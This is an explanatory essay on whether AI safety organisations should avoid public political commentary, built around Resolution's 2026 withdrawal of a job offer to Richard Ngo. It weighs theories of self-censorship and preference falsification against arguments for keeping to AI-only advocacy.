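# Whether AI safety organisations should avoid public political commentary, and what intellectual taboos cost AI governance

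## The question and the 2026 dispute that sharpened it

AI safety organisations are research institutes, campaign groups and other bodies whose stated purpose is to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. The people who work in them disagree about how much to say publicly about politics. Some think that silence on controversial subjects deprives the field of understanding and allies. Others think that any opinion on an unrelated subject reduces the credibility that the whole field shares and needs when it approaches governments. A dispute in summer 2026 sharpened this disagreement. A new research organisation called Resolution had offered the researcher Richard Ngo a post and then, by his account, withdrew it over political opinions he had published.

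### What AI safety organisations do, and what they ask for

Much of the work is technical. Dung and Mai (2025) define alignment research in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* as work on techniques to ensure that AI systems do not cause harm. They add that every such technique has failure modes, conditions under which there is a real chance that it will not keep a system safe, and that the field has therefore turned towards combining several techniques. Other organisations test models for dangerous abilities or study how companies and states might behave as the technology improves.

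A smaller part of the field works on AI governance, the laws, institutions and agreements that steer how AI is built and used. It usually asks governments to license the developers of the most powerful models, require tests before release, make companies report accidents, and negotiate treaties so that no country has to act first. In July 2026, for example, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such requests fail unless officials and legislators are willing to listen, and people in the field call that willingness political capital. It matters even to researchers who prefer technical work, because a proof that a training method is unsafe does little good if nobody with authority acts on it.

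### Three kinds of political speech

Arguments about whether AI safety organisations should "be political" tend to conflate three very different kinds of speech. Core political speech is a public statement on a policy that the organisation exists to influence, such as licensing, testing or a treaty. Unrelated political commentary is a public statement on a controversial subject outside AI policy, such as immigration, race, housing or a foreign war. A party endorsement asks people to support a party or its candidates. Organisations and their employees can each do any of these in their own name.

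| | An organisation speaks | An individual speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Core political speech | An institute publishes a brief in favour of mandatory testing | An employee signs an open letter on the pace of AI development |
| Unrelated political commentary | An institute issues a statement on a foreign war | A researcher posts about immigration from a personal account |
| Party endorsement | A campaign group tells its supporters which candidate to back | A researcher speaks at a candidate's rally |

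A critic who calls an institute too political because it lobbies for licensing is objecting to the institute's purpose. Even if a researcher should be free to post about immigration, it does not follow that the institute should post about it too. A rule against endorsements does not prevent party alignment, meaning ties to one party through staff, funding, policies or reputation, because those ties can form without any endorsement.

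Two of the boundaries are soft. Outsiders do not always separate the organisation from the individual, especially when the organisation is small and each name on its website stands out. The boundary between core speech and unrelated commentary is also soft. The definitions above classify speech by subject, so a post about immigration is unrelated commentary even if its author believes that the history of migration holds lessons for AI. Ngo believes something similar about several controversial subjects, and a definition cannot settle whether he is right.

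### "Politics is the Mind-Killer"

Many people in AI safety came to it through two overlapping communities. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, has funded and staffed much of the field. The rationalist community is centred on the forum LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others first developed many of the arguments about AI risk. Rationalists had a view about political talk well before they had any influence on policy, and they usually trace that view to one short essay.

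Yudkowsky (2007), in *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, argues that people still approach political arguments as fights because, in the small groups where humans evolved, being on the wrong side of one could get a person killed. They treat arguments as soldiers. Once they pick a side, they feel bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because conceding a point feels like betraying an ally. Even people who weigh evidence fairly in their work as scientists can stop doing so once an issue becomes partisan.

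The essay's main example comes from artificial intelligence. In a standard puzzle from nonmonotonic reasoning, the study of inferences that new information can overturn, all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Students must decide whether Nixon is a pacifist. Yudkowsky asks what anyone gained by picking Nixon. The choice distracts students from the logic, and it may make Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses and discourage them from entering the field. So the worry about political remarks driving away recruits was there from the start, in 2007, when the recruits were Republicans.

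Yudkowsky's advice was narrow. Writers making a point about science or rationality should not take their examples from contemporary politics if they can avoid it. If the point is itself about politics, they can use a historical example such as Louis XVI. He said explicitly that he was not asking readers to be apolitical. He called politics an important domain to which individuals should apply their rationality, but he objected to using it to learn rationality, or to discuss rationality with people who were not already rational. He wrote that someone whose real subject is a ban on teaching evolution should discuss the ban, but without blaming the whole Republican Party, since some readers may be Republicans. He did not discuss lobbying there, or what an organisation should publish or whom it should hire.

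The norm that grew from the essay goes further than the essay itself. Yudkowsky published *Politics is the Mind-Killer* on 18 February 2007, according to LessWrong's later rerun of it. The rerun includes the community's summary, which begins its advice with "If you must talk about politics", a sterner wording than the original's. The title also became the name of a series by Yudkowsky on how politics damages thinking. Later posts that link to the essay include the forum's introduction for newcomers (February 2009), its posting and commenting guidelines (September 2017), a moderators' notice on discussing elections (January 2020) and a post titled *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* (January 2021). In June 2022 one user asked whether anyone could write about abortion policy on the forum without being heavily downvoted.

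Some people linked to the essay to argue with it, so the links don't measure agreement. In January 2012 one poster complained that "Politics is the mind-killer" was itself the mind-killer. In August 2025 a contributor to the EA Forum, the equivalent site for effective altruists, called politics a blind spot of the movement.

Critics inside the community mostly grant that Yudkowsky never told anyone to avoid thinking about politics, but they object to the essay's effect. It opens by warning that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about politics, and readers who doubt their own self-control may respond by avoiding the whole subject, including the parts that bear on who will control powerful AI. Defenders reply that people on the forum use the slogan to discourage fighting over who should hold power, and hardly ever to discourage studying politics. They add that alignment researchers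 spend more time on bargaining and conflict between AI systems than ordinary AI researchers do. That is probably true, but it answers a slightly different charge, because researchers who know game theory well may still know very little about Congress.

### The Resolution case

At the start of summer 2026, Resolution was called Sequent. Its founders came mainly from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute, where Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist, and from Timaeus, a research group whose leaders included Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who had given up a tenured post. In Resolution's launch announcement, they described a large nonprofit that would look, before anyone built superintelligent AI, for principled reasons to expect it to be safe. They meant to combine mathematical theory with experiments, automate as much of the research as they could,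 and have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

Some of what they wrote then reads differently in light of what followed. They expected the scientific reputation of their senior people to help attract strong theorists, and said a shortage of experienced researchers was one of the things holding the field back. They promised research directors, who would report to Irving, substantial autonomy over hiring and team culture. The founders were also willing to speak publicly about AI. They wrote that "we might need to yell", and that they had chosen not to simply join an AI company because they wanted to be free to speak out if their research turned up only obstacles to alignment.

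Two weeks after the launch, the founders changed the name because, Resolution explained, a friend's start-up was already called Sequent. Coefficient Giving, a major AI safety funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million six weeks after the first conversation. According to Resolution's funding announcement, $108 million of this is a base commitment, and the other $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and the need for computing power. Coefficient Giving was initially the only funder. By early August, the organisation had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff, according to a notice in *Open Thread 445* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that many rationalists read.

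Irving, Hoogland and Murfet, three of the seven founders, already knew Richard Ngo. He joined OpenAI in 2021, where he worked on safety and then governance, and resigned in November 2024. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reported that he told colleagues it had become harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world. After leaving, he posted often, and controversially, about politics.

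Ngo is the source for what happened next, in an account he published a few weeks after Resolution offered him a job. Hoogland, Murfet and Irving each spoke with him informally before the offer, which was for a post as a staff research scientist with no management duties. He would work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to be an agent that pursues goals. He signed a few days later. Soon afterwards he messaged Hoogland about a politics curriculum he had been running and suggested running its next round before he started, so that nobody would take it for Resolution's work. The disputed subjects Ngo lists from the curriculum include the feminisation of academia, racial differences in IQ and anti-white racism. The curriculum also includes psychoanalytic and rationalist writing.

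Hoogland remarked on the controversial parts and arranged for himself and Murfet to meet with Ngo. Before the meeting, once Ngo knew they were worried, he wrote to offer ways of limiting the association, such as leaving Resolution out of his Twitter profile, and said he would not hold them to their commitments. He expected them to voice concerns at the meeting, perhaps to ask him to drop the curriculum, but they told him they wanted to rescind the offer.

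He then had a long conversation with each side of the leadership, first Hoogland and Murfet, later Irving. He learned from Irving that the curriculum had prompted the decision but that his tweets were the larger worry. Irving cited in particular a thread in which Ngo sorted and criticised different views of nationhood, which led to an exchange with the journalist Kelsey Piper.

According to Ngo, the reason was that Irving hoped to hire academics new to alignment and feared they would stay away if they saw such posts from an early member of staff. Ngo did not get the impression that any particular candidate had said they would. Irving also told him that equivalent left-wing posts would have led to the same decision.

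This is one party's account. Ngo paraphrases Irving, Hoogland and Murfet throughout, and the only message he quotes is his own. The account is not especially self-serving, since he credits Resolution with making the offer when it already had some sense that he was controversial, and concedes that he should have raised the curriculum before he signed. But his report of a private conversation is the only evidence on the two points that matter most for the wider argument: what Irving feared, and whether Irving would have treated a left-wing researcher the same way. The second point is also hypothetical, so even a record of the conversation could not confirm it.

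Resolution's finances make the stated reason easier to believe. Nearly a third of its grant depended partly on hiring, so its leaders had reason to care about recruits whatever they thought of Ngo's politics. But Ngo does not report that anyone mentioned the grant to him, and some readers of his account suspected that the concern about recruits was a pretext and that the founders did not want to work with a political opponent. Others answered that founders with that motive would probably not have made him the offer. The suspicious readers replied that the founders had not yet seen the curriculum when they made it.

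Readers also disagreed about the posts themselves. Several found the thread on nationhood mild. Others thought it irrelevant and cited other people's posts on race and deportation that Ngo had shared. He replied that sharing a post did not mean endorsing everything its author wrote.

Ngo concluded that Resolution had acted wrongly, judged both by the principle of free inquiry and by its own aims, and that he could no longer recommend working there. He promised a longer piece on how the alignment community keeps defeating its own purposes, and took up that theme in August in a series of posts titled *What just happened*. He argues there that the community set out to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities and achieved the reverse. Some commenters doubted that a better course had been available, since making AI more capable was always the easier job. In a later part, *What just happened?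 Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Ngo admits that he once downvoted a post, probably because he feared the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. This is a minor example unrelated to race or immigration, but it is a first-hand account of someone in the field helping to bury an argument for reasons other than its merits.

### The claims to be tested

Whether Resolution treated Ngo fairly concerns one employer and one job, but the dispute also made public several claims about AI safety as a whole. Most of them appeared in Ngo's message to the founders or in the replies to his account. These claims are partly factual, so evidence can bear on them.

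- Did AI governance side with the Democrats, and did this alienate the movement around Donald Trump? Ngo says that it did both, and that a field more devoted to truth-seeking a decade ago would have been less likely to. The party record can speak to the first half. The second half needs a view of what would have happened otherwise.

- Would AI have divided the parties whatever the field did? One reply to Ngo held that AI safety still has bills with support in both parties and is in a reasonably good position. On this view the issue will turn partisan by about 2028 in any case, because voters will be paying more attention to it.

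- Does an expert's political speech cost credibility, and does the cost spread to colleagues and employers? Irving's reported fear assumes that it does. Ngo thinks the risks run both ways. He told the founders that with the Trump administration ordinary EA opinions were a bigger liability than his own, and that a right-winger on the staff would bring a net gain in political capital.

- What do intellectual taboos, rules that punish stating or examining a claim whatever the evidence for it, do to a field of research? Ngo holds that they cost far more than most people expected, and offers as his example the populist upheavals of the past decade, which he says took almost all intellectuals by surprise. He also thinks that fear of discussing colonialism honestly has left the field vague about how a more capable group disempowers a less capable one. If he is right, the damage should be visible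 in fields where researchers have kept away from a subject, and somebody should be able to say how large it was.

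## The case for speaking openly on controversial subjects

Ngo's message to Resolution's founders contains his case for speaking, though he did not number his steps. Put in order, they run like this:

1. AI strategy depends on understanding wider political and intellectual failures. Academia has been slow to take artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) seriously, and that slowness has causes in how academia has changed. Colonial conquest is probably the best precedent for disempowerment by AI.
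2. Taboos on discussing such subjects cost much more than most people expect.
3. A field with a stronger commitment to truth-seeking a decade ago would have been less likely to side with one party.
4. While Donald Trump is president, a right-wing colleague would add to an organisation's political capital.

Ngo concludes that his posts on controversial subjects do not damage the cause and probably help it. His argument rests on claims about consequences, so any step could turn out to be false.

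In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, where he published the message, Ngo also makes an ethical argument from free inquiry, a principle he thinks is especially important for people who lead research organisations. He adds that decisions like Resolution's make it risky for younger researchers, who lack his savings, to follow the truth wherever it leads. This argument doesn't depend on any of the four steps. Someone could think that an employer wrongs a researcher by punishing opinions even when those opinions drive away recruits. Someone who cares only about consequences, however, should stop supporting open speech if it turns out to do more harm than good. Ngo accepts both arguments, and readers who argued with him often answered one with an objection to the other. The rest of this section is about consequences.

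### How Ngo came to the argument

While he still worked at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) made a related complaint, unconnected to left-right politics, in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. Without accusing anyone of selfishness, he called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking" because it tends to do things that increase its power, such as raising large sums, seeking influence in governments and companies, and giving preference in jobs and grants to people who already worry about AI. He argued that outsiders cannot easily check motives, so they judge a movement by its effect on the balance of power, and they push back. He listed backlash that had already come, including attacks on billionaire funding and a movement of accelerationists who champion open-source AI. He recommended work that the public would see as legitimate, such as informing people and designing safeguards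 against concentrated power. He also thought it mattered more that decision-makers were competent than that they already shared the field's worries.

Ngo (2025) turned to politics in the ordinary sense in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, a talk he gave at an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2024 and published the next spring. The talk divides the history of the field into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the main ideas. In the second, they built organisations, including OpenAI. In the third, which Ngo dates roughly from ChatGPT and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, their actions began to affect whole countries. A start-up founder can reasonably gamble on a huge success, because the worst outcome is that the company goes bust, but someone who shapes a national law can do as much harm as good. People in the third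 wave therefore have to worry about whether their effect is positive at all, and Ngo thinks they can't judge that without understanding the large social forces around them. He offered Dominic Cummings, who ran the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, as a model of this kind of thinking, whatever one makes of the result.

He used environmentalism as a warning. He said that environmentalists had caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, that environmental law had become the biggest obstacle to clean energy in America, and that opposition to geoengineering and to genetically modified "golden rice" had done great harm. He asked listeners to take these claims at about 80% of the strength with which he stated them, and he credited the movement with directing money into solar power.

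The first claim is too strong, even at 80%. One reader pointed out that coal, oil and gas companies were causing climate change regardless of what happened to nuclear power. One can still defend the weaker claim that a movement with good aims can obstruct technologies that would serve those aims. Ngo suggested how this could happen in AI. Restrictions on open models might stall research into how models work inside, and central control of AI might make it easier for an AI, or a small group of people, to seize power.

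But by Ngo's own account, environmentalists spoke constantly about politics and were wrong about policy. The lesson for AI safety would be to listen carefully to critics of regulation, which is a matter of core political speech. It is hard to see how that lesson justifies posting about immigration.

In the talk, Ngo also described how the parties might divide over AI. People who fear anarchy, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, want central control, and he associated them with Democrats and East Coast institutions. He associated Republicans and the West Coast with people who fear concentrated power and want openness and decentralisation. He thought both fears reasonable, said he leaned towards the second, and worried that the two camps would end up almost at war. He wanted rules that both could trust, with checks and balances like those in the US Constitution.

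One reader objected that Ngo had taken Elon Musk's talk of decentralised, "truth-seeking" AI at face value, and Ngo agreed that he should have separated what people in politics promise from what they want. Another noted that fear of concentrated power is not unique to the right, since the American left already distrusts corporate power and is keen to break up large technology companies. Ngo replied that the left was less likely to oppose the growth of state power, though he accepted that this could change.

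Ngo has since argued more directly that three right-wing ideas help with AGI. The first is that politics should stop assuming people are equal in ability, because the gaps between unaided humans, humans who use AI well, and AIs themselves will be far larger than any today. The second is protectionism. A small country that opens its markets to a much larger one gets richer but may lose control of its affairs, and Ngo compares this to the position the whole human economy will soon be in when it faces AI-run companies. The third is national conservatism, the view that a government owes its first loyalty to its own people. He points out that a fully automated country could flourish while none of the humans in it benefited.

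These ideas are the best support for Ngo's first step because they show how a political idea can help with an AI question. The protectionist argument is a real contribution, though it is open to serious objections. One reader answered that Qing China tried protectionism during the industrial revolution and much smaller nations came to dominate it. The ideas don't obviously need the most controversial material that Ngo presents with them. He introduces the first idea through Nathan Cofnas, a philosopher who claims that left-wing egalitarianism depends on a taboo against discussing cognitive differences between groups. But someone can predict a vast gap between humans and AIs whatever they think about differences among humans, even if they have no view on the subject.

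By August 2026 he was writing mainly about courage. In *What just happened* he blames much of the field's failure on an extreme fear of criticising powerful people in public. The series lists four mistakes that the field is still making, and a reply, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, quotes them. One is that people give up clear thinking about politics to conform, as they once gave up clear thinking about AGI to adopt the outlook of mainstream machine learning.

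Another mistake on the same list is trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously. This fits poorly with the claim that a right-wing colleague would bring political capital, because political capital in Washington is most useful to people who want to persuade the government. Ngo has also said that he is uninterested in almost all the AI governance work that others in the community fund. These positions don't quite contradict each other, since he told the founders that political capital should not weigh much with them and that he raised it only to show that the risks ran both ways. Still, they mean that the fourth step appeals to what he supposed Resolution wanted and does little to explain his own reasons for posting.

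### How silence spreads

Ngo asserts that a taboo does more harm than people expect, but mostly doesn't explain why. Economists developed a theory about thirty years ago that would explain it.

Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a view one does not privately hold because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he supposes that people deciding what to say in public weigh the effect on what society does, the effect on their reputation, and the satisfaction of speaking their mind. One voice among thousands hardly changes what society does, so in practice people choose between protecting their reputation and speaking their mind. The damage to reputation shrinks as more people say the same thing, so each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak before speaking becomes worth it.

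Suppose ten people privately share an unpopular view. The first will voice it whatever anyone else does. The second will voice it once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. When the first person speaks, the second follows, then the third, until all ten have spoken.

If the second person keeps quiet, perhaps because an employer has withdrawn a job offer, nine people remain who would speak in the right company. The first still speaks, but the next most willing person will speak only after hearing two others, so the other eight stay silent. No one has changed their mind, but an observer who judges opinion by what people say in public will conclude that the view has almost no support.

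How much a group loses depends on who falls silent. If the missing person is the one who waits for *k* others, exactly *k* of the remaining nine will speak. Losing the tenth person silences no one else, losing the sixth leaves five voices, and losing the first leaves none. On average, across the ten possible losses, four and a half of the remaining nine speak. Adding one person can also reverse the loss. If the second person is gone and a newcomer arrives who will speak whether or not others do, there are two voices, so the third person joins in and everyone else follows.

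The example is a small version of one that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 about a crowd of a hundred potential rioters. Kuran used the same reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including many participants: nobody could see the thresholds. Ngo says something similar about the populist upheavals of the past decade, and Kuran's reasoning gives his second step a mechanism. People count only the punished speaker as lost, but the punishment may also keep several others from speaking.

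I spaced the thresholds evenly to make the collapse as dramatic as possible, but in a group where four people would speak regardless, losing one of them changes little. The mechanism also works equally well for false views, so a cascade shows that people agree but not that they are right.

Kuran thought that silence also does harm more slowly, because people who hide a view also hide the facts and arguments behind it, which leaves others with less to base their own opinions on. Over time, an idea that people were afraid to voice can become one that nobody thinks of. For a research field this is worse than a misleading count of opinions, because an anonymous survey can't recover an argument that nobody has made.

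Glenn Loury, another economist, explained in a 1994 essay on self-censorship how suspicion of people who speak out can become accurate. Listeners infer people's character from what they say. Suppose that a hundred people oppose a popular measure, ninety for decent reasons and ten out of malice. If all of them speak, a listener who assumes malice is wrong nine times out of ten. If eighty of the decent ones stay silent to avoid suspicion, twenty speakers remain and half of them are malicious. The listener's suspicion is now reasonable, which gives the last ten decent speakers even more reason to stop.

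Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, discussed the effect on science in "Kolmogorov Complicity", a 2017 essay named after the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who publicly went along with Stalin's government while doing great mathematics. Alexander imagines a government that insists on a trivial falsehood, that lightning comes after thunder. Curious people notice the error, honest people say so, and the authorities have to punish them and then protect the falsehood with further falsehoods about light and sound. A taboo on a subject that hardly matters ends up removing the people a science most needs. This would be a serious worry for Resolution, which wants original theorists. But Kolmogorov's own career counts against this argument, since he kept quiet and remained one of the best mathematicians of his century.

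Ngo has first-hand evidence that something like this happened in AI safety. He recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster progress towards AGI would help safety by using up spare computing power before it could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Ngo says he flinched from the possibility that Altman was insincere, and only fully stopped believing him when he heard of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. According to *What just happened*, this kind of fear, together with a strong habit of assuming good faith, stopped people from establishing openly who was reasoning honestly. As Kuran would predict, people had private doubts but could not tell how many others shared them.

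Ridicule had a similar effect earlier. Holden Karnofsky, who directed Open Philanthropy's first grants on AI risk in 2015, had heard the arguments in 2007. He later explained that he discounted them largely because their proponents had no impressive endorsements and many people he spoke to found the proponents' views silly.

In both cases the suppressed subject was AI. An institute could forbid its staff to discuss immigration and still encourage them to criticise OpenAI by name. Ngo would answer that people who learn to avoid one subject out of fear will avoid others too. That is plausible, but his anecdotes don't show whether it is true.

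Ngo's closest attempt at a test concerns internet censorship. He claims that rationalists largely overlooked its growth because most of its targets were right-wingers they found distasteful, and that AI companies then copied the methods of social media companies. One reader objected that they had never thought censorship acceptable because it hurt the far right; they just hadn't heard that it was an important trend. Ngo replied that this is what it looks like when a community's attention is diverted. That may be true, but it would look the same if people had ignored the subject because they judged it unimportant, so the reader's experience doesn't show whether the cause was a taboo or an ordinary choice of priorities.

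### Thinking about a subject and posting about it

If AI strategy depends on politics, AI researchers should think about politics, but they could do that in seminars, in private documents or over dinner. The case for speaking openly also requires a reason to do that thinking in public.

One reason to speak openly is that strangers can correct mistakes, as happened after Ngo's talk. He showed a chart on which the American economy grew by roughly 55% between 2000 and 2022 and Europe's by 35%, and he attributed the gap to regulation. A reader pointed out that the American population had grown by about 20% over the same period and the European by about 5%. With European population growth, the American economy would have grown by about 36% (1.55 ÷ 1.20 × 1.05 ≈ 1.36), almost exactly Europe's figure. Other readers then produced evidence of a real and widening gap in productivity, and the first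 reader amended the comment to say that sources disagree about the past. Everyone who followed the exchange ended up better informed than Ngo had been, whereas a private circle of people who already agreed with him would probably not have questioned the chart.

The same exchange shows that speaking openly on controversial subjects can draw attention away from AI. Ngo had gone to Boston to talk about AI, but one reader wondered whether any comment in the forum's history had changed more minds than one about European productivity.

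Publication matters less for Ngo's historical example, colonial conquest. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, has written about the conquistadors as precedents for an AI takeover, citing how small Spanish forces overcame far larger societies. Ngo calls this work a big exception to the general silence, and says that it still misses many potential insights. But Kokotajlo published it under his own name in the field's own forum, which suggests that the subject is more neglected than forbidden. A historian could extend the work without saying anything about present-day immigration.

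Private discussion can also solve part of the threshold problem. If ten people would each speak if the others did, an anonymous survey will reveal this. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* suggests a pledge for employees of AI companies that takes effect only when enough people have signed it, so nobody has to go first. Neither method supplies missing arguments, and a closed group can make errors that outsiders would quickly catch. So there is a good case for publishing careful work on controversial subjects where it bears on AI, but a much weaker one for the short posts and shared links that make up most political talk online.

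Ngo's plans fit that division better than his rhetoric does. He told the founders he would not want to join Resolution if he planned to spend a significant share of his time on politics, and that his research was moving towards foundational questions anyway.

The claim about political capital has a similar gap. It supports hiring a conservative, but a conservative who never posts about race would bring the same access with less trouble. Several readers also doubted that Ngo was the right sort of conservative. One argued that rationalists had long since absorbed the ideas of libertarians, national security hawks and neoreactionaries (an anti-democratic current of the online right), so an organisation that wanted missing perspectives should look for religious conservatives and populists. Another thought that claims about race and intelligence were so unpopular that even Trump's movement would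 avoid them. However, one reader guessed that right-wingers in AI research tend to hide their politics to protect their careers. If so, one visible conservative might lead several more to be open about their views, as the newcomer does in the threshold example. No one in the exchange named an official whom Ngo's presence would have won over.

### Content and tone

The ten people in the example respond only to how many others have spoken, but real people also care who has spoken and how. Suppose the first person speaks so crudely that each of the other nine needs to hear one more person speak before joining in. The second person now waits for two others and the third for three, so again only the first person speaks. A crude speaker can have the same effect on a group as the loss of its second-boldest member. This is a problem for the argument that provocative posts help break taboos.

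Loury discusses a speech that was condemned almost entirely for its manner. In 1988 Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, spoke on the fiftieth anniversary of the Nazi pogrom of November 1938. He tried to explain how Hitler had looked to ordinary Germans at the time, but didn't make it clear enough that he was describing their view and not sharing it. Many listeners thought he was sympathetic, and he resigned the next day. According to Loury's theory, when malicious people also speak on a subject, an audience listens for signs of which kind of speaker it has, and someone who omits the expected signs will look malicious even if every sentence is true.

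Much of the argument over Ngo's posts was about signs of this sort. A reader who called some of his attitudes distasteful objected to his willingness to share posts from an account that celebrates deportations. The reader said his beliefs were not the trouble, since many people on the forum find taboo hypotheses plausible. The account's cruelty, racial hostility and lack of interest in truth bothered the reader much more than support for deportation as a policy.

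Ngo first asked whether there was anything specific to object to. When others quoted the account's posts, he agreed that they were distasteful but would not call them reprehensible. He refused because he did not want to help people use the appearance of liberal norms to push society towards an illiberal left, and because he thought the old liberal norms had proved unstable and needed replacing. He described his refusal as a kind of inaction, which he considers a safer policy than action.

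A sympathetic reader told Ngo that writing several paragraphs about why he wouldn't condemn something was not inaction, and that his defensiveness was itself polarising. Ngo largely accepted this, calling his first question defensive and a mistake. He said that if he had been really curious, he would have looked through the account, agreed that it was distasteful and saved everyone a long argument. He believed he had shared only one of its posts.

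More importantly, he also conceded that over the previous year he had to some extent failed to speak up about Trump's bad behaviour, including various kinds of corruption, while reacting strongly to similar conduct on the left. He said he intended to fix that, and admitted to a period of lashing out more than he now endorses. This matters for the third step of his argument, where he blames AI governance for siding with the Democrats. A commentator who criticises only one side does not correct that problem, and if the whole field criticised only the left, it would become aligned with the Republicans instead.

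Ngo rejects the general advice to be more careful because he thinks people can use it to suppress almost any new idea. Machine learning researchers could always find something careless in early arguments about AGI. He recalls that colleagues at OpenAI urged one another to be careful, saying this would preserve political capital, when they were mostly afraid of making Altman angry. He has a point, because advice that applies to every case doesn't help anyone decide a particular one. He also admits that his own lack of care over details has led him astray, and says fixing this is one of his main priorities.

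Ngo's objection does not apply to more specific advice. When he presented his three ideas about AGI as right-wing, one reader asked whether the label was necessary, since it turned any discussion of protectionism into a declaration of loyalty. Ngo called this reasonable and said he would try leaving it out next time. Another reader liked the label because it helped people find similar ideas, but a sentence in the text could do that just as well. Dropping a label, reading an account before defending it and criticising both parties by the same standard would not weaken his arguments, and it is hard to see what truth these habits would suppress.

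### Norms without power

In *What just happened*, Ngo wants individuals to demand honest public conversations about what went wrong, and to decide whom to work for and whom to fund by how sincerely people take part. One critic of the series replied that better norms in what is essentially an academic community will have little effect on the world. Even a flawed regulator has more effect than a well-argued post. The critic would divide the field into an intellectual arm, where people can speak freely, and political and financial arms that bargain with governments and investors in terms they already understand. The critic also thinks the field now has its best chance yet to win political action and would waste it by turning inwards.

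*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* agrees with Ngo that the field trades away clarity about politics, but asks whether people who cared about safety ever had enough power to act differently. If a dispute inside an AI company can be won only when half the staff are on the right side, and only 5% are, courage will achieve little and recruitment should come first. OpenAI's history partly supports this. Its safety-minded staff lost most of their internal battles, and they did best when former employees, Nobel laureates and two state attorneys general applied pressure from outside.

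The objection is partly right, but it assumes that someone knows the true percentage. If half of a company's staff privately want a slowdown but only 5% of staff say so, managers see 5% support, and so do the 45% who want a slowdown but stay silent. Open speech is one way a group can find out how much support it has. However, these employees need to hear each other's views on the company's AI, which they can share without agreeing on immigration or even knowing each other's views on it.

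## The case for speaking only about AI

Many people who favour restraint would agree with Ngo that the field has been too timid about AI companies, but they disagree with the rest of his posts. They think a researcher who wants governments to act on AI should say so as forcefully as the evidence allows, and should keep quiet in public about immigration, housing and foreign wars.

### The asteroid and the shared account

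*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay published on LessWrong in July 2026, begins with an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She goes on television, testifies to Congress and founds an Asteroid Deflection Institute. Between appearances she tweets constantly about zoning reform. Her opinions on zoning may be right, but people who read them will wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has attention to spare. They start to see it as one more political cause rather than an emergency.

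The essay accepts that AI safety must engage in politics, because the movement asks governments to regulate computing power and sign treaties with their rivals. It calls this "load-bearing" politics, roughly meaning core political speech, and calls everything else "hobby politics". It argues that hobby politics reduces the movement's credibility with people who don't already agree with it, and that one person's posts reduce this credibility for everyone else in the movement.

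Part of the worry about the astronomer is that people will doubt her sincerity. That would be a little unfair, since a tweet takes a minute and even cancer surgeons have other interests. One reader of the essay pointed to Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, who posts almost daily about climate change but also about dozens of other subjects. The reader had never doubted that Stallman thought climate change an existential threat. The author replied that posts on other subjects still push away people who disagree with them and do nothing for the main cause. This argument is better than the one about sincerity because it applies even when everyone believes the speaker.

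The author proposes three rules:

1. Safety organisations formally commit to nonpartisanship. They make no endorsements, except perhaps ones based on AI safety, and take no position on anything but AI.
2. The more public someone's role is, the more they keep their other causes to themselves.
3. The field deliberately cultivates champions on both the left and the right.

The author thinks the champions are necessary because universal appeal did not stop climate change from dividing the parties. The rule about public roles would not have settled the Resolution case, because Ngo's job there would not have been a public one but he was already well known for his posts. A rule based on audience size would have restricted him much more than one based on job titles.

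A contributor to the EA Forum has made more practical suggestions, based on a theory by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. In their account, a small circle of officials, experts and interest groups can manage an issue quietly for years, changing policy in small steps. Once the parties start fighting over it, policy can change suddenly and for ideological reasons. The contributor fears that policy could suddenly turn against safety rules. The recommendations are annual briefings for both parties, early access to findings for journalists of different political leanings, forums where experts can agree on standards before a partisan fight begins, and a confidential database of incidents at AI companies, modelled on one in aviation. The contributor also thinks AI safety should neither merge with nor attack AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as biased models and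 that the contributor associates with the left.

The contributor calls these suggestions tentative and claims no expertise in politicisation. Most of the suggestions are actions to take, such as organising a briefing, and few involve staying silent.

### Professionals and influencers

Max Winga works on messaging at ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligent AI. Before that he was a physicist doing technical safety research. He divides public figures into influencers and professionals. Influencers build an audience around themselves, and their followers want to know what they think about everything. Professionals represent a body of knowledge or an organisation, and people listen to them because they are credible. Winga thinks anyone building a platform as an expert on AI risk is a professional, and that far too many of them post like influencers.

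His example is an invented scandal about a species of Alpine worm, which lets him avoid taking a side himself, much as Yudkowsky advised. An AI expert called Steve has an audience divided between people who like the worms, people who hate them and people who avoid the subject. If Steve posts that he hates them, Winga expects four bad results:

- Steve alienates some of the people who like the worms.
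- His opponents get an easy way to attack him. When he approaches politicians who like the worms, the AI industry can show them the post and ignore his arguments about AI.
- People start to associate the whole effort to prevent AI risk with hating the worms, so the same attack works on colleagues who have never mentioned them.
- He doesn't change anyone's mind about the worms, because his audience came to him for AI.

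The last of these is more a missing benefit than a harm, but the argument depends on it, because if Steve could change minds about the worms, he might reasonably accept losing some credibility.

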